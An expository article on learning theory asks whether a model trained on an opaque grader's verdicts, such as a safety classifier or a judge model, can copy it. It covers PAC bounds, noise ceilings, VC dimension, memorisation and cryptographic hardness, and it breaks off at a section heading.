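# Whether a learned model can copy an opaque grader's verdicts

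## What it means to copy a grader

A grader is any person or system that labels outputs, most simply with one of two verdicts: safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect, pass or fail. Examples include content moderators, programs that compare answers with a key, and large language models instructed to judge another model's replies. A grader is opaque when outsiders see only its verdicts, and not the rule, internal parameters or reasons behind them. Developers and researchers often train a second model, the copy, on a sample of an opaque grader's verdicts, in the hope that it will give the same verdicts on new inputs. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a program can infer from examples and how much data and computing it needs, gives conditions under which that hope is justified. It also includes proofs, many of which rest on unproven but widely held assumptions, that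 no practical amount of data and computing is enough to copy some graders.

Most copies exist because the grader is slow or expensive. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) lists the cost of running a large judge model on every output among its objections to such judges. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) adds latency and the need to keep data on local machines, and describes small classifiers trained on the labels of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and Singh (2025) report that their best CPU classifier matched the best transformer running on a GPU on prompts from familiar sources, at roughly a fifth of the deployment cost.

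Some developers copy a grader to train a model against it. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its trial outputs, needs far more scores than human raters can supply, so developers fit a reward model to the raters' verdicts and use it to score the outputs. An auditor who can query a company's safety filter but cannot inspect its workings may train a readable copy, such as a short list of conditions, and study that. The findings apply to the filter only to the extent that the copy agrees with it.

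### The formal problem

Let X be the set of possible inputs and D a probability distribution over X, for example the distribution of messages that a chatbot receives in a week. The grader is a function f from X to {0, 1}, and the copy is another such function h. With x drawn from D, the error of the copy is

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)],

and its agreement with the grader is one minus the error. Both numbers depend on D. A copy that agrees with a filter on 99% of ordinary messages may agree far less often on messages from people trying to defeat the filter. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares the situation to that of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

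Agreement differs from accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which a verdict is right by some independent standard. Researchers who study model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its answers, call agreement "fidelity". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) associates accuracy with an attacker who wants to steal a working model, and fidelity with one who wants to gather information about the target. Only the second needs a copy that reproduces the target's mistakes. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of inputs and a copy agrees with it on 95%. The copy's accuracy is then between 75% and 85%, depending on whether the disagreements fall where the grader was right or where it was wrong. A perfect copy is right on exactly 80%, because it makes all the grader's mistakes. Using agreement to measure accuracy therefore requires some further assumption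 about how the grader errs. That caution applies to results such as the one in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), which derives a lower bound on accuracy against an unobserved truth from agreement with pooled human labels.

The standard account of when a learner can find a good h goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. It carries the name PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The learner knows a concept class C, a set of labelling rules to which the grader is assumed to belong, but not which member of C the grader is. It receives random inputs from D together with the grader's verdicts. An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every grader f in C, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a copy whose error is at most ε. The error parameter ε is there because very rare inputs may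 never turn up in the sample. The confidence parameter δ covers the chance that the sample as a whole is unrepresentative. Theorists call the algorithm efficient if its running time, and with it the number of verdicts it uses, grows only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the demands stricter. (Valiant's own definition used a single parameter for both purposes and allowed the copy to err in one direction only; the version here is the modern one in Servedio's survey.)

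Nobody can inspect an opaque grader to check the assumption that f belongs to C, but anyone can test the finished copy. If the copy's true error exceeds 1%, the chance that it matches the grader on 300 fresh inputs from D is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test doesn't require knowing how the grader works, so the difficulty lies in finding a copy that passes it.

### Learning a rule by striking out conditions

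Suppose a grader passes a customer-service reply only if it meets every condition on a hidden list. The learner can see four features of each reply: whether it greets the customer, whether it cites a source, whether it mentions a price and whether it runs over 200 words. The learner starts with all eight possible conditions, one requiring and one forbidding each feature. The grader then passes a short reply that greets the customer, cites a source and mentions no price. Any condition this reply violates cannot be on the list, so the learner strikes out four: "must not greet", "must not cite a source", "must mention a price" and "must run over 200 words". Next, the grader passes a long reply with a greeting, no source and no price. This rules out "must cite a source" and "must not run over 200 words", leaving "must greet" and "must not mention a price".

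The learner never strikes out a true condition, because every passed reply satisfies it. The copy can therefore err only by being too strict. If many passed replies have all satisfied a surplus condition, few replies that deserve to pass are likely to violate it, so it does little harm.

A short calculation shows how many verdicts are enough. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule matches the grader on one random input with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent inputs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the learner chooses among |H| rules, the chance that any bad one still fits after m verdicts is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives

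m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3²⁰ rules of the "all of these" type, or about 3.5 billion, because a rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of 532 verdicts, although there are more than a million possible inputs.

PAC learning lets the copy take any form, as long as it too is fast to run. Suppose a grader passes a reply that meets every condition on at least one of three hidden lists. Servedio shows that no efficient algorithm can learn this class of graders if the copy must also consist of three lists, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. But any such grader can be rewritten as a single long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "a or b or c", with one item from each original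 list. The learner can then strike out these compound conditions just as it struck out simple ones. With 20 features, there are at most 40³, or 64,000, of them. Failing to recover a grader's own rule therefore does not show that the grader is impossible to copy.

### Random examples and membership queries

A learner with only a log of past verdicts cannot choose which inputs were graded. Someone with access to the grader can also compose an input and ask for the verdict, which theorists call a membership query. Valiant allowed for both. His learner could call a routine named EXAMPLES, which returned random positive cases, and another named ORACLE, which answered queries and in practice might be a human expert or a database of past observations. He also noted that a black box "whose workings are unknown" to its owner could serve as the oracle, so that someone else could learn a rule that approximates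 it. His oracle gave more information than a verdict on one complete input, because it also accepted partly specified inputs and reported whether every way of filling in the blanks would count as positive.

Even ordinary queries can save a lot of work. Suppose a grader's inputs have 1,000 features but its verdict depends on only three. Servedio reports that no known method of learning from random examples under an arbitrary distribution is faster than brute force. There are about 166 million sets of three features to try. With queries, the learner can start with two inputs that received opposite verdicts and make a hybrid by changing one to match the other on half of the features where they differ. The hybrid's verdict must differ from one of the original verdicts, so the learner keeps the hybrid and that original, which differ in only half as many features. Repeating this about ten times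 isolates one feature that affects the verdict.

### Why copying can fail

The simplest cause of failure is too few verdicts. In the formula above, the number of verdicts needed grows with ln |H|, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to write down a rule from the class. If the grader had tossed a coin once for every possible input and stored the results, its verdicts on some inputs would carry no information about the rest, and copying it would require the complete table. For classes with infinitely many rules, the VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way) replaces ln |H|.

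A learner may also have plenty of labels and still need too much computation. For the class of all rules that fit in 10,000 bits, the formula shows that about 139,000 verdicts, a modest data set, are enough to single out a good rule at 5% error and 99% confidence. But there are 2^10,000 candidates, and the formula gives no method for finding one that fits the data except trying them. Striking out is a shortcut for "all of these" rules. Valiant observed in 1984 that there is no shortcut for the class of all reasonably small circuits if secure ciphers exist. This is because the class includes pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key and which no efficient test can tell from random functions without that key. Results of this kind have to assume that some problem is hard. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, finding a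 rule that fits the data would be quick too.

Finally, the copy may lack information that the grader has. A moderator who looks up the sender's history can pass a message from one account and block the same words from another, and a copy that reads only the message cannot tell the two cases apart. *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* (Kearns and Schapire, 1994) adapts PAC learning to such situations. One of its examples is a college where whether a borderline applicant gets in depends on which admissions officer reads the application. The paper replaces the yes-or-no rule with a function that assigns each input a probability of a positive label, but the learner still sees only the labels.

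In each case, the developer sees the copy's agreement with the grader stop short of the target. More data fixes this only when the cause is a shortage of labels. If the barrier is computational, querying the grader or making a narrower assumption about it may help. If the copy lacks information, it needs an input that includes more.

### The noise ceiling

Many graders vary from run to run. People do, and so do language models that judge the same text twice. Let p(x) be the probability that the grader labels input x "unsafe". A copy that answers "unsafe" on x agrees with a fresh verdict with probability p(x), and one that answers "safe" agrees with probability 1 − p(x). The best it can do is to give the likelier verdict every time, so the highest possible agreement is the average over D of

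max(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

Randomising cannot raise a copy's agreement above this limit, called the noise ceiling. If the grader answers "unsafe" with probability p and the copy does so with probability q, they agree with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is always greatest at q = 0 or q = 1. Kearns and Schapire give the same optimal rule, which is to predict the positive label exactly when its probability is at least one half.

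Now run the grader twice, independently, on the same input. Both verdicts are "unsafe" with probability p² and both are "safe" with probability (1 − p)², so the grader agrees with itself at the average of

p(x)² + (1 − p(x))².

If p is 0.9 on every input, the ceiling is 90% and the self-agreement is 82%. A copy can therefore agree with the grader more often than the grader agrees with itself, because a second run of the grader sometimes gives the less likely verdict and the copy never does. The gap is widest at p = 0.75, with figures of 75% and 62.5%, and it disappears when the grader always gives the same verdict on an input or gives each verdict half the time.

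Practitioners have often treated agreement between human annotators as the limit on a model's performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound for a classifier. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran simulations in which models exceeded that bound, especially when the annotators were noisy and followed different underlying rules.

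In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three radiologists with the majority verdict of five others, who had each labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine conditions. Where all five had agreed, the three matched the majority 95% of the time on average. Where the five had split three to two, the three matched it 63% of the time, close to the 60% that such a split predicts. A model that always returned the majority verdict would therefore match one of the three only 63% of the time on the split cases, so a low score there is no evidence of a poor copy.

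An evaluator who knows only the grader's average self-agreement s can still bound the ceiling on a copy's agreement with the grader. It lies between s and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2, or between 82% and 90% when s = 82%. The upper bound applies if the grader is equally inconsistent on every input, and the lower bound applies if it is certain on some inputs and equally likely to give either verdict on the rest. The evaluator can also train the copy to match the majority verdict of three runs instead of a single verdict. If each run returns "unsafe" with probability 0.9 on every input, the majority is "unsafe" with probability 0.972, so the ceiling is 97.2%.

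Noise also makes learning harder. A single mistaken pass makes the striking-out method delete a condition that belongs on the list, and no later verdict restores it. Servedio describes algorithms that still learn "all of these" rules efficiently when every verdict has the same chance, below one half, of being flipped at random. When the errors follow no such pattern, theorists settle for agnostic learning, which requires only that the copy's error rate be within ε of that of the best rule in the class, however poor that rule is. Even this is hard, because an efficient agnostic method for "all of these" rules would yield an efficient PAC method for graders that accept any one of many lists, and nobody has found one in the four decades since Valiant's paper.

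Evaluators usually measure self-agreement by submitting the same item several times, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does with three identical runs per item. Reruns capture only the grader's randomness. The moderator who consults account histories may always give the same verdict on the same case, for a self-agreement of 100%, and still treat identical messages from different senders differently. For a copy that sees only the message, p(x) then lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the ceiling is below 100%. To estimate the ceiling, an evaluator has to compare the grader's verdicts on different cases that look the same to the copy.

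## A grader whose verdicts follow no pattern

Take again the grader that tossed a fair coin once for each of its N possible inputs and stored the results in a table. It never contradicts itself, so its noise ceiling is 100%. (A grader that tosses the coin again at every request is a different case. Its noise ceiling is 50%, and Servedio points out that nobody can learn a useful predictor for it.)

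Now suppose a learner has the verdicts on m different inputs, and the next input comes from a uniform draw over all N. With probability m/N, the learner has seen that input before and can repeat the verdict. Otherwise, the verdict depends on a toss that had no influence on anything the learner has seen, so any answer is wrong with probability one half. No learner can have a lower expected error than

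(1 − m/N)/2,

and a learner that simply memorises the verdicts achieves it.

For inputs of 20 bits, N is 2^20, or 1,048,576. After 100,000 verdicts the expected error is still about 45%, compared with 50% for a learner with no data. Because almost 950,000 inputs remain unseen, fewer than one table in a million gives an error outside the range 45.0% to 45.5%. An error of 5% requires the verdicts on 90% of the inputs, or about 944,000. If inputs arrive at random, with repeats, collecting that many takes about 2.4 million draws. Membership queries only let the learner avoid repeats, because no input is more informative than another, and extra computing power doesn't help.

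If a grader gives verdicts at random but favors one of them, a copy can often agree with it without having learned anything about which inputs it blocks. For example, if the grader answers "unsafe" on 10% of inputs, a copy that always answers "safe" agrees with it on the other 90%. A copy's agreement rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate from always giving the grader's most common verdict.

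The learner's expected error also depends on how often each input occurs. If 1,000 of the million inputs made up 90% of the traffic, a learner that had memorised those 1,000 verdicts would have an expected error of about 5%, even though it could only guess the rest.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Tossing a coin for every input makes all 2^N possible tables equally likely, so the calculation above is an average over every possible grader. The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, concerns the same average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs is exactly 50% when averaged over all two-verdict problems. For example, if there are three inputs and the verdicts on two are known, exactly two tables fit the data, and they give opposite verdicts on the third.

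Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between models. The developer tries each one on verdicts held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The theorem implies that the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all tables. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) acknowledges that it is hard to produce an actual target on which anti-cross-validation wins, although the theorem guarantees that there are as many such targets, weighted by performance, as targets on which it loses.

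This does not mean that all learners are equally good at copying the graders people build. The 2020 paper expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Performance therefore depends on how well the learner's biases match the targets it is likely to meet, and learners perform equally well when every target is equally likely. Real graders are not drawn at random from all possible tables of verdicts. Fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits, because there are too few short descriptions, whereas a working grader is a very short description of its own table. For example, the eight billion parameters of Llama Guard 3 occupy about 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, while a table of verdicts on every string of just five bytes would have 1.1 trillion entries.

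Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a learner should instead have a universal preference for simple explanations, and give an algorithm that performs well on all compressible problems under what they call reasonable assumptions. The 2023 paper argues empirically that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are already biased towards it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that standard methods can be justified, but maintains, following the theorem, that any procedure that maps data to conclusions must have some inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. To copy a grader, a learner needs a bias that suits that grader. The verdicts must also have some regularity to learn, though a fast learner may fail to find it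 even when it has a short description, as graders with a secret key show.

### VC dimension and the number of verdicts

The coin-toss argument also applies to a narrower class of graders if the class can behave like a coin-toss table on some part of the input space. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label the set in every possible way. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

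For graders that block every reply longer than some secret limit, d = 1. Depending on the limit, they can pass or block any single reply, but no limit blocks a 100-word reply and passes a 200-word one. For the "all of these" rules with 20 features, d = 20. It is at least 20 because, given 20 replies that each lack a different feature and have the other 19, a rule can fail any chosen group of them and pass the rest by requiring only the features that the chosen replies lack. For the class of all tables on N inputs, d = N.

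Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, sets out the classic bounds on how many random verdicts a PAC learner needs. For an error ε of at most 1/8 and a failure probability δ of at most 1/100, it needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

verdicts, and also at least ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ). In the other direction, any learner that outputs a rule from the class that fits all its data succeeds with a number of verdicts proportional to

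(1/ε) · (d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

For decades these bounds differed by the factor log(1/ε). Hanneke removed that factor with a learner that takes a majority vote of many rules trained on overlapping parts of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a majority vote of only three rules is enough, with each rule fitted to a separate third of the data. The number of verdicts necessary and the number sufficient both grow in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

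The constants in these theorems are of little use for planning. For the 20-feature rules, at 5% error and 99% confidence, the lower bounds are 12 and 88 verdicts, and the counting formula for finite classes showed that 532 are enough. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem has a constant of ten million, which would put the sufficient number at almost five billion. For the class of all tables on 20-bit inputs, the lower bound alone is about 655,000.

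The proof of the (d − 1)/(32ε) bound repeats the coin-toss calculation with a distribution chosen to be hard for the learner. It uses a shattered set of d inputs. One input appears with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. With ε at 5%, the common input accounts for 60% of draws and the rare ones together for 40%. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a grader for every possible labelling, so one can pick the grader by tossing a coin for each rare input.

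The learner now receives (d − 1)/(32ε) random verdicts. On average only (d − 1)/4 of them concern rare inputs, so each rare input has at least a three-in-four chance of being absent from the data. The copy is wrong half the time on absent inputs, so its expected error is at least 8ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3ε, three times the permitted amount. Since the rare inputs contribute at most 8ε, the error must exceed ε with probability at least 2/7. This probability is an average over all the labellings, so for at least one grader in the class the learner fails at least that often. PAC learning at this confidence allows only one failure in 100.

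The argument depends on both a worst-case grader and a worst-case distribution of inputs. Little follows from it about a particular grader in the class, which may be easy to copy, or about inputs that arise ordinarily.

### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks made theorists take that gap seriously. The classic upper bound guarantees a good copy only if the copy comes from a class of limited VC dimension. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether successful image classifiers meet that condition. They replaced every training label in two standard data sets with a random one and trained the usual networks with unchanged settings. The data sets were CIFAR10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The figures below are for Inception networks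 trained without regularisation (the usual measures against overfitting).

| Data set | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy for CIFAR10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. With two common regularisation methods switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels.

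Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of values that describe each input, can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs. They project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then place a hinge, a point where the network's output can change slope, just before each projected input. Moving along the line, they choose the slope after each hinge so that the output matches the next label, which doesn't change the output for earlier inputs. For the CIFAR10 images, which they cropped to 2,352 values each, 102,352 weights would be enough, while their small Inception network had 1.65 million.

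A developer therefore can't tell whether a model has copied the grader by checking that it reproduces all of its training verdicts. The two CIFAR10 networks in the table have the same training accuracy, but one learned a great deal and the other learned nothing that applies to new images. Only verdicts on inputs absent from the training data can distinguish the two cases, and any repeated inputs in the test can inflate the score. If 60% of the test inputs also occur in the training data, a copy that memorised a table of fair-coin verdicts averages 80% overall but only 50% on the new inputs.

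The experiment also rules out the simplest explanation of why networks succeed on real labels, which is that their model class is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learner that generalises well without a simple model class. If a network can fit any labels, the VC upper bound gives no useful guarantee, and the good results must depend partly on the data and on how training selects one rule among the many that fit.

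Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied how networks behave when there is a pattern to find in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained 100 networks from different starting points, each for a single pass over the data. With real data, the networks consistently got some examples right and others wrong. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were about what chance alone would produce. In another experiment, they randomised 20% to 80% of the labels and found that the networks learned the general pattern before memorising the random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they memorised the random labels.

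During the later phase, the boundaries between classes also became more complex. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of images for which a change too small for a person to notice could make the network give a different label. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation of random labels with little harm to learning on real ones. A developer copying a grader that usually follows a rule but makes arbitrary exceptions can use both findings, by stopping training when agreement on held-out verdicts peaks and by adding dropout. Neither method will recover exceptions missing from the data. Arpit and colleagues tested networks that are small by current standards, and they used image data.

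Researchers have since measured how much arbitrary material language models can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that memorisation of uniformly random data levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested a different family of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random labels and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the researchers fitted the line. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examined adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving a pretrained model's own weights unchanged. Its figure of 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignores sequences the adapter only partly learned.

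The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, but even at the lowest, any modern language model could store the complete coin-toss table for 20-bit inputs. The table contains about a million bits, which would take about 1.3 million parameters at 0.78 bits per parameter, or about 290,000 at 3.6 bits. The obstacle to copying such a grader is therefore obtaining its verdicts. When the verdicts do follow a pattern, having too much data to memorise may even help. In the 2025 experiments, models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to generalise, while their memorisation of individual examples declined.

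### Inputs that no efficient program can generate

The lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) assumes a distribution spread over a large shattered set. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) ask where such inputs would come from. PAC learning requires success under every distribution, including ones from which no efficient program could draw a single input. They require success only under samplable distributions, which an efficient program can generate from random bits. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton first studied this version in 1993. If every physical process can be simulated efficiently, as many computer scientists believe, all distributions that occur in practice are samplable.

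The central idea of the 2025 paper is an evasive set, which is a set of inputs that efficient programs nearly always miss. A set H is evasive, with parameters ε and k, if for every distribution that a program of a given size can generate, one can remove k members from H so that the probability of drawing any of the others is below ε. The k members may be different for each program. Without this removal, no set would qualify, because a program can have one member of H written into it and output that member every time. A longer program can store more members.

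A counting argument proves that large evasive sets exist. If H is chosen at random, with each string included with a small probability, then any one distribution that spreads its weight thinly is very unlikely to put much of it on H. The chance that it does shrinks exponentially as k grows. When k is somewhat larger than s/ε, the sum of these chances over all programs of size s is less than one, so some choice of H evades every program.

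A grader could pass every input outside H and judge those inside it from a table filled in by coin tosses. The class of all such graders shatters H, so its VC dimension is the size of H, which can be exponential in the length of the inputs. Yet a simple learner succeeds on samplable data by memorising the verdicts in its training set and answering "pass" to everything else. This requires no information about which inputs belong to H.

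The copy errs only on members of H that were missing from its sample. Those outside the k favourites have a combined probability below ε, so they add less than ε to the error. A favourite that turns up with probability p adds p only if all m random draws missed it, and so contributes p(1 − p)^m on average. This is at most 1/(em), where e is about 2.718, because a common input is unlikely to be missed and a rare one costs little. The expected error is thus at most

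ε + k/(em).

With ε at 1% and k at 1,000, a sample of 100,000 verdicts gives an expected error below 1.4%. The same number of verdicts left an error of 45% on the uniform coin-toss table.

Theorem 1 of the paper proves, without relying on any unproven assumption, that there is a concept class of exponential VC dimension that a learner can learn in polynomial time, and so from polynomially many verdicts, on every samplable distribution. Standard PAC learning would need exponentially many verdicts for the same class. The theorem is limited as a model of practice because most of the graders in the class amount to lookup tables of exponential size, which no company could store or run.

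Theorem 2 covers efficient graders and relies on two assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography already depends on this assumption. The second, which is new, is that explicit evasive sets exist. These sets have more than polynomially many members and evade all efficient programs, although an efficient program can check whether a given input belongs to them. Under both assumptions, some class of efficiently computable graders takes more than polynomial time to learn in standard PAC learning but only polynomial time on samplable distributions. The construction replaces the coin-toss table inside H with a pseudorandom function.

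Blanc and colleagues support the second assumption by showing that it holds relative to a random oracle, meaning that every program can consult the same enormous table of coin tosses. They also show that an outright proof of the assumption would settle a famous open question by establishing that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could draw nearly uniform members from any set whose membership is easy to check, and the explicit evasive set that the assumption requires could not exist.

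These theorems make a large VC dimension weaker evidence that a grader can't be copied in practice. An auditor who knows only that a safety filter belongs to a class with an enormous VC dimension cannot conclude that a model trained on a sample of ordinary traffic will fail to copy it well. But both constructions work because the grader gives one default verdict on nearly every input that a program can produce outside a short list. Nobody has shown that a real moderator or safety classifier behaves this way, and the resulting copy has learned nothing about the difficult inputs.

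Restricting the inputs to samplable distributions doesn't help the learner with the coin-toss table at the start of this section either. Twenty coin tosses generate a uniform 20-bit input, so the uniform distribution is samplable, and the error after 100,000 verdicts is still 45%. The restriction helps only when the inputs on which the grader is unpredictable are hard to generate.

Even then, the guarantee can depend on how much computation goes into generating the inputs. Theorem 3 of the same paper shows that some classes can be learned from polynomially many verdicts when the generating program has size at most s, but need exponentially many for some programs larger by a factor of roughly n · log s, where n is the number of bits in an input. A copy that works well on ordinary messages could therefore fail on messages from someone who uses more computation to write them. Blanc and colleagues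 treat samplability as a minimum requirement for realistic data. They leave open what quantity replaces VC dimension in determining how many verdicts a learner needs when the inputs are samplable.

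## A grader that uses a secret key

The coin-toss table is hard to copy because it has no description much shorter than itself. A grader with a secret key can be just as hard to copy, even if it has a short description, runs quickly and always gives the same verdict on the same input.

Suppose a platform sends half of its posts to human reviewers and doesn't want authors to predict which half. Its program mixes the text of each post with a secret 128-bit key and sends the post to review if the first bit of the result is 1. Anyone with the key can reproduce every verdict, but if the mixing step is what cryptographers call pseudorandom, a learner without the key can collect millions of verdicts and still do no better than a coin toss on the next post.

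### Enough verdicts, too many keys

A 128-bit key can take 2^128 values, so the class contains at most that many rules. For an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the counting formula for finite classes gives

(1/0.01) · (ln 2^128 + ln 100) = 100 · (88.7 + 4.6) ≈ 9,300 verdicts.

By comparison, a model needs the verdicts on 98% of the inputs, more than a million, to reach an error of 1% on the coin-toss table for 20-bit inputs.

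A learner with 9,300 random verdicts therefore has enough information, but it still has to find a key that fits them. At a trillion keys a second, trying every key would take about 10^19 years. Doubling the key length from 128 to 256 bits raises the sufficient number of verdicts only to about 18,200, but it raises the number of keys from 2^128 to 2^256.

To rule out a shortcut like the striking-out method, theorists need an assumption about the function that does the mixing.

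### One-way and pseudorandom functions

An efficiently computable function g is one-way if every efficient program, given only g(x) for a random n-bit x, has a negligible chance of finding an input that g maps to g(x). A chance is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. Multiplication of two large random primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product on a conventional computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

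A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_s for each key s, and an efficient program with the key can compute f_s(x). The security condition involves a tester, which is any efficient program with access to a sealed box. The box contains either f_s, for a random key s, or a coin-toss table. The tester may submit inputs of its choice, using earlier answers to choose later ones, and then outputs 1 or 0. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient tester,

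|Pr[output 1 with f_s in the box] − Pr[output 1 with the table in the box]|

is negligible.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build such a family, which they loosely describe as random access to an enormous pad of coin tosses. Their construction uses a pseudorandom generator G, an efficient program that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from 2n coin tosses. Let G₀(s) be the first half of the output on s and G₁(s) the second half. Now picture a binary tree with the key at its root. If a node holds the string z, its left child holds G₀(z) and its right child holds G₁(z). The input gives a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. For the input 101, the program computes G₁(s), applies G₀ to the result and then applies G₁ to that. In general,

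f_s(x₁x₂…xₙ) = G_xₙ(… G_x₂(G_x₁(s)) …).

A grader can use the first bit of the final string as its verdict. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 leaves, far more than any computer could store, but a single verdict takes only 128 calls to G.

The proof that this works replaces the strings in the tree with coin tosses, one level at a time from the root down. Before the first replacement the box contains f_s, and after the last it contains a coin-toss table. If some tester can tell these apart, its output must change noticeably at one of the n levels. A tester that makes q queries visits at most q nodes on that level, so the change comes from replacing at most q outputs of G with random strings. The tester can therefore be used to test G itself, with an advantage smaller by a factor of at most nq. Since n and q are polynomial, that advantage is still more than negligible, which contradicts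 the assumption about G.

Servedio notes that pseudorandom functions exist if any one-way function exists. In practice, programmers use standard ciphers such as AES, which accepts 128-bit keys. Their evidence that the outputs are pseudorandom is more than two decades of failed attacks.

### Using a copy to break the grader

Valiant offered his observation about secure ciphers as circumstantial evidence that some easily computed rules cannot be learned efficiently. This can be proved using pseudorandom functions, assuming only that such functions exist.

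Suppose an efficient learner could copy keyed graders, meaning that for a random key it would produce, with probability 99%, a copy that errs on at most 1% of random inputs. We could use it to test whether a box contains a keyed grader or a coin-toss table. We first run the learner, using the box to answer every request for a verdict. We then give 100 fresh random inputs to both the box and the copy, and count how often their verdicts match. If the count is at least 75, we output "keyed", and otherwise we output "table".

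If the box contains a keyed grader, the count reaches 75 in about 99% of runs, because a copy with 1% error almost never gets more than a few of the 100 wrong. If the box contains a table, the verdicts on the fresh inputs come from coin tosses that had no influence on the copy, unless the learner has already seen one of those inputs, which practically never happens with 128-bit inputs. The copy then matches about 50 of the 100, and the chance that it matches 75 or more is about one in 3.5 million. This procedure is efficient and almost always tells the two boxes apart. The definition of a pseudorandom function rules out any such procedure, so the learner cannot exist.

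Even a poor copy would be enough to break the function. If the learner produced copies that agreed with the grader 51% of the time, one could compare a copy with 100,000 fresh verdicts and set the cutoff at 50.5% agreement. If the verdicts came from a table of coin tosses instead, agreement would exceed that cutoff less than once in a thousand trials. The same method detects any advantage over guessing that shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial.

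The procedure runs the learner without relying on how it works, so the proof covers neural networks, lists of conditions and every other kind of efficient copy. The proof is also stronger in one respect than the VC lower bound, which needed a worst-case grader and a worst-case distribution. This proof uses a random key and uniformly random inputs, so it shows that nearly every grader in the family is hard to copy on inputs that anyone can generate.

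Membership queries, which let the learner choose its inputs, make no difference to the argument because the definition of a pseudorandom function already lets the tester choose inputs. The halving method from the first section, which finds a relevant feature by making hybrids of two inputs, worked because the grader's verdict depended on only 3 of its 1,000 features. A keyed grader's verdict depends on every bit of the input, since changing any one bit sends the computation down a different path in the tree and flips the verdict about half the time. Queries do help if there are few possible inputs. If the platform's program used only 20 bits of each post, a learner could submit all 1,048,576 combinations and store the answers.

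### A learner that can label its own examples

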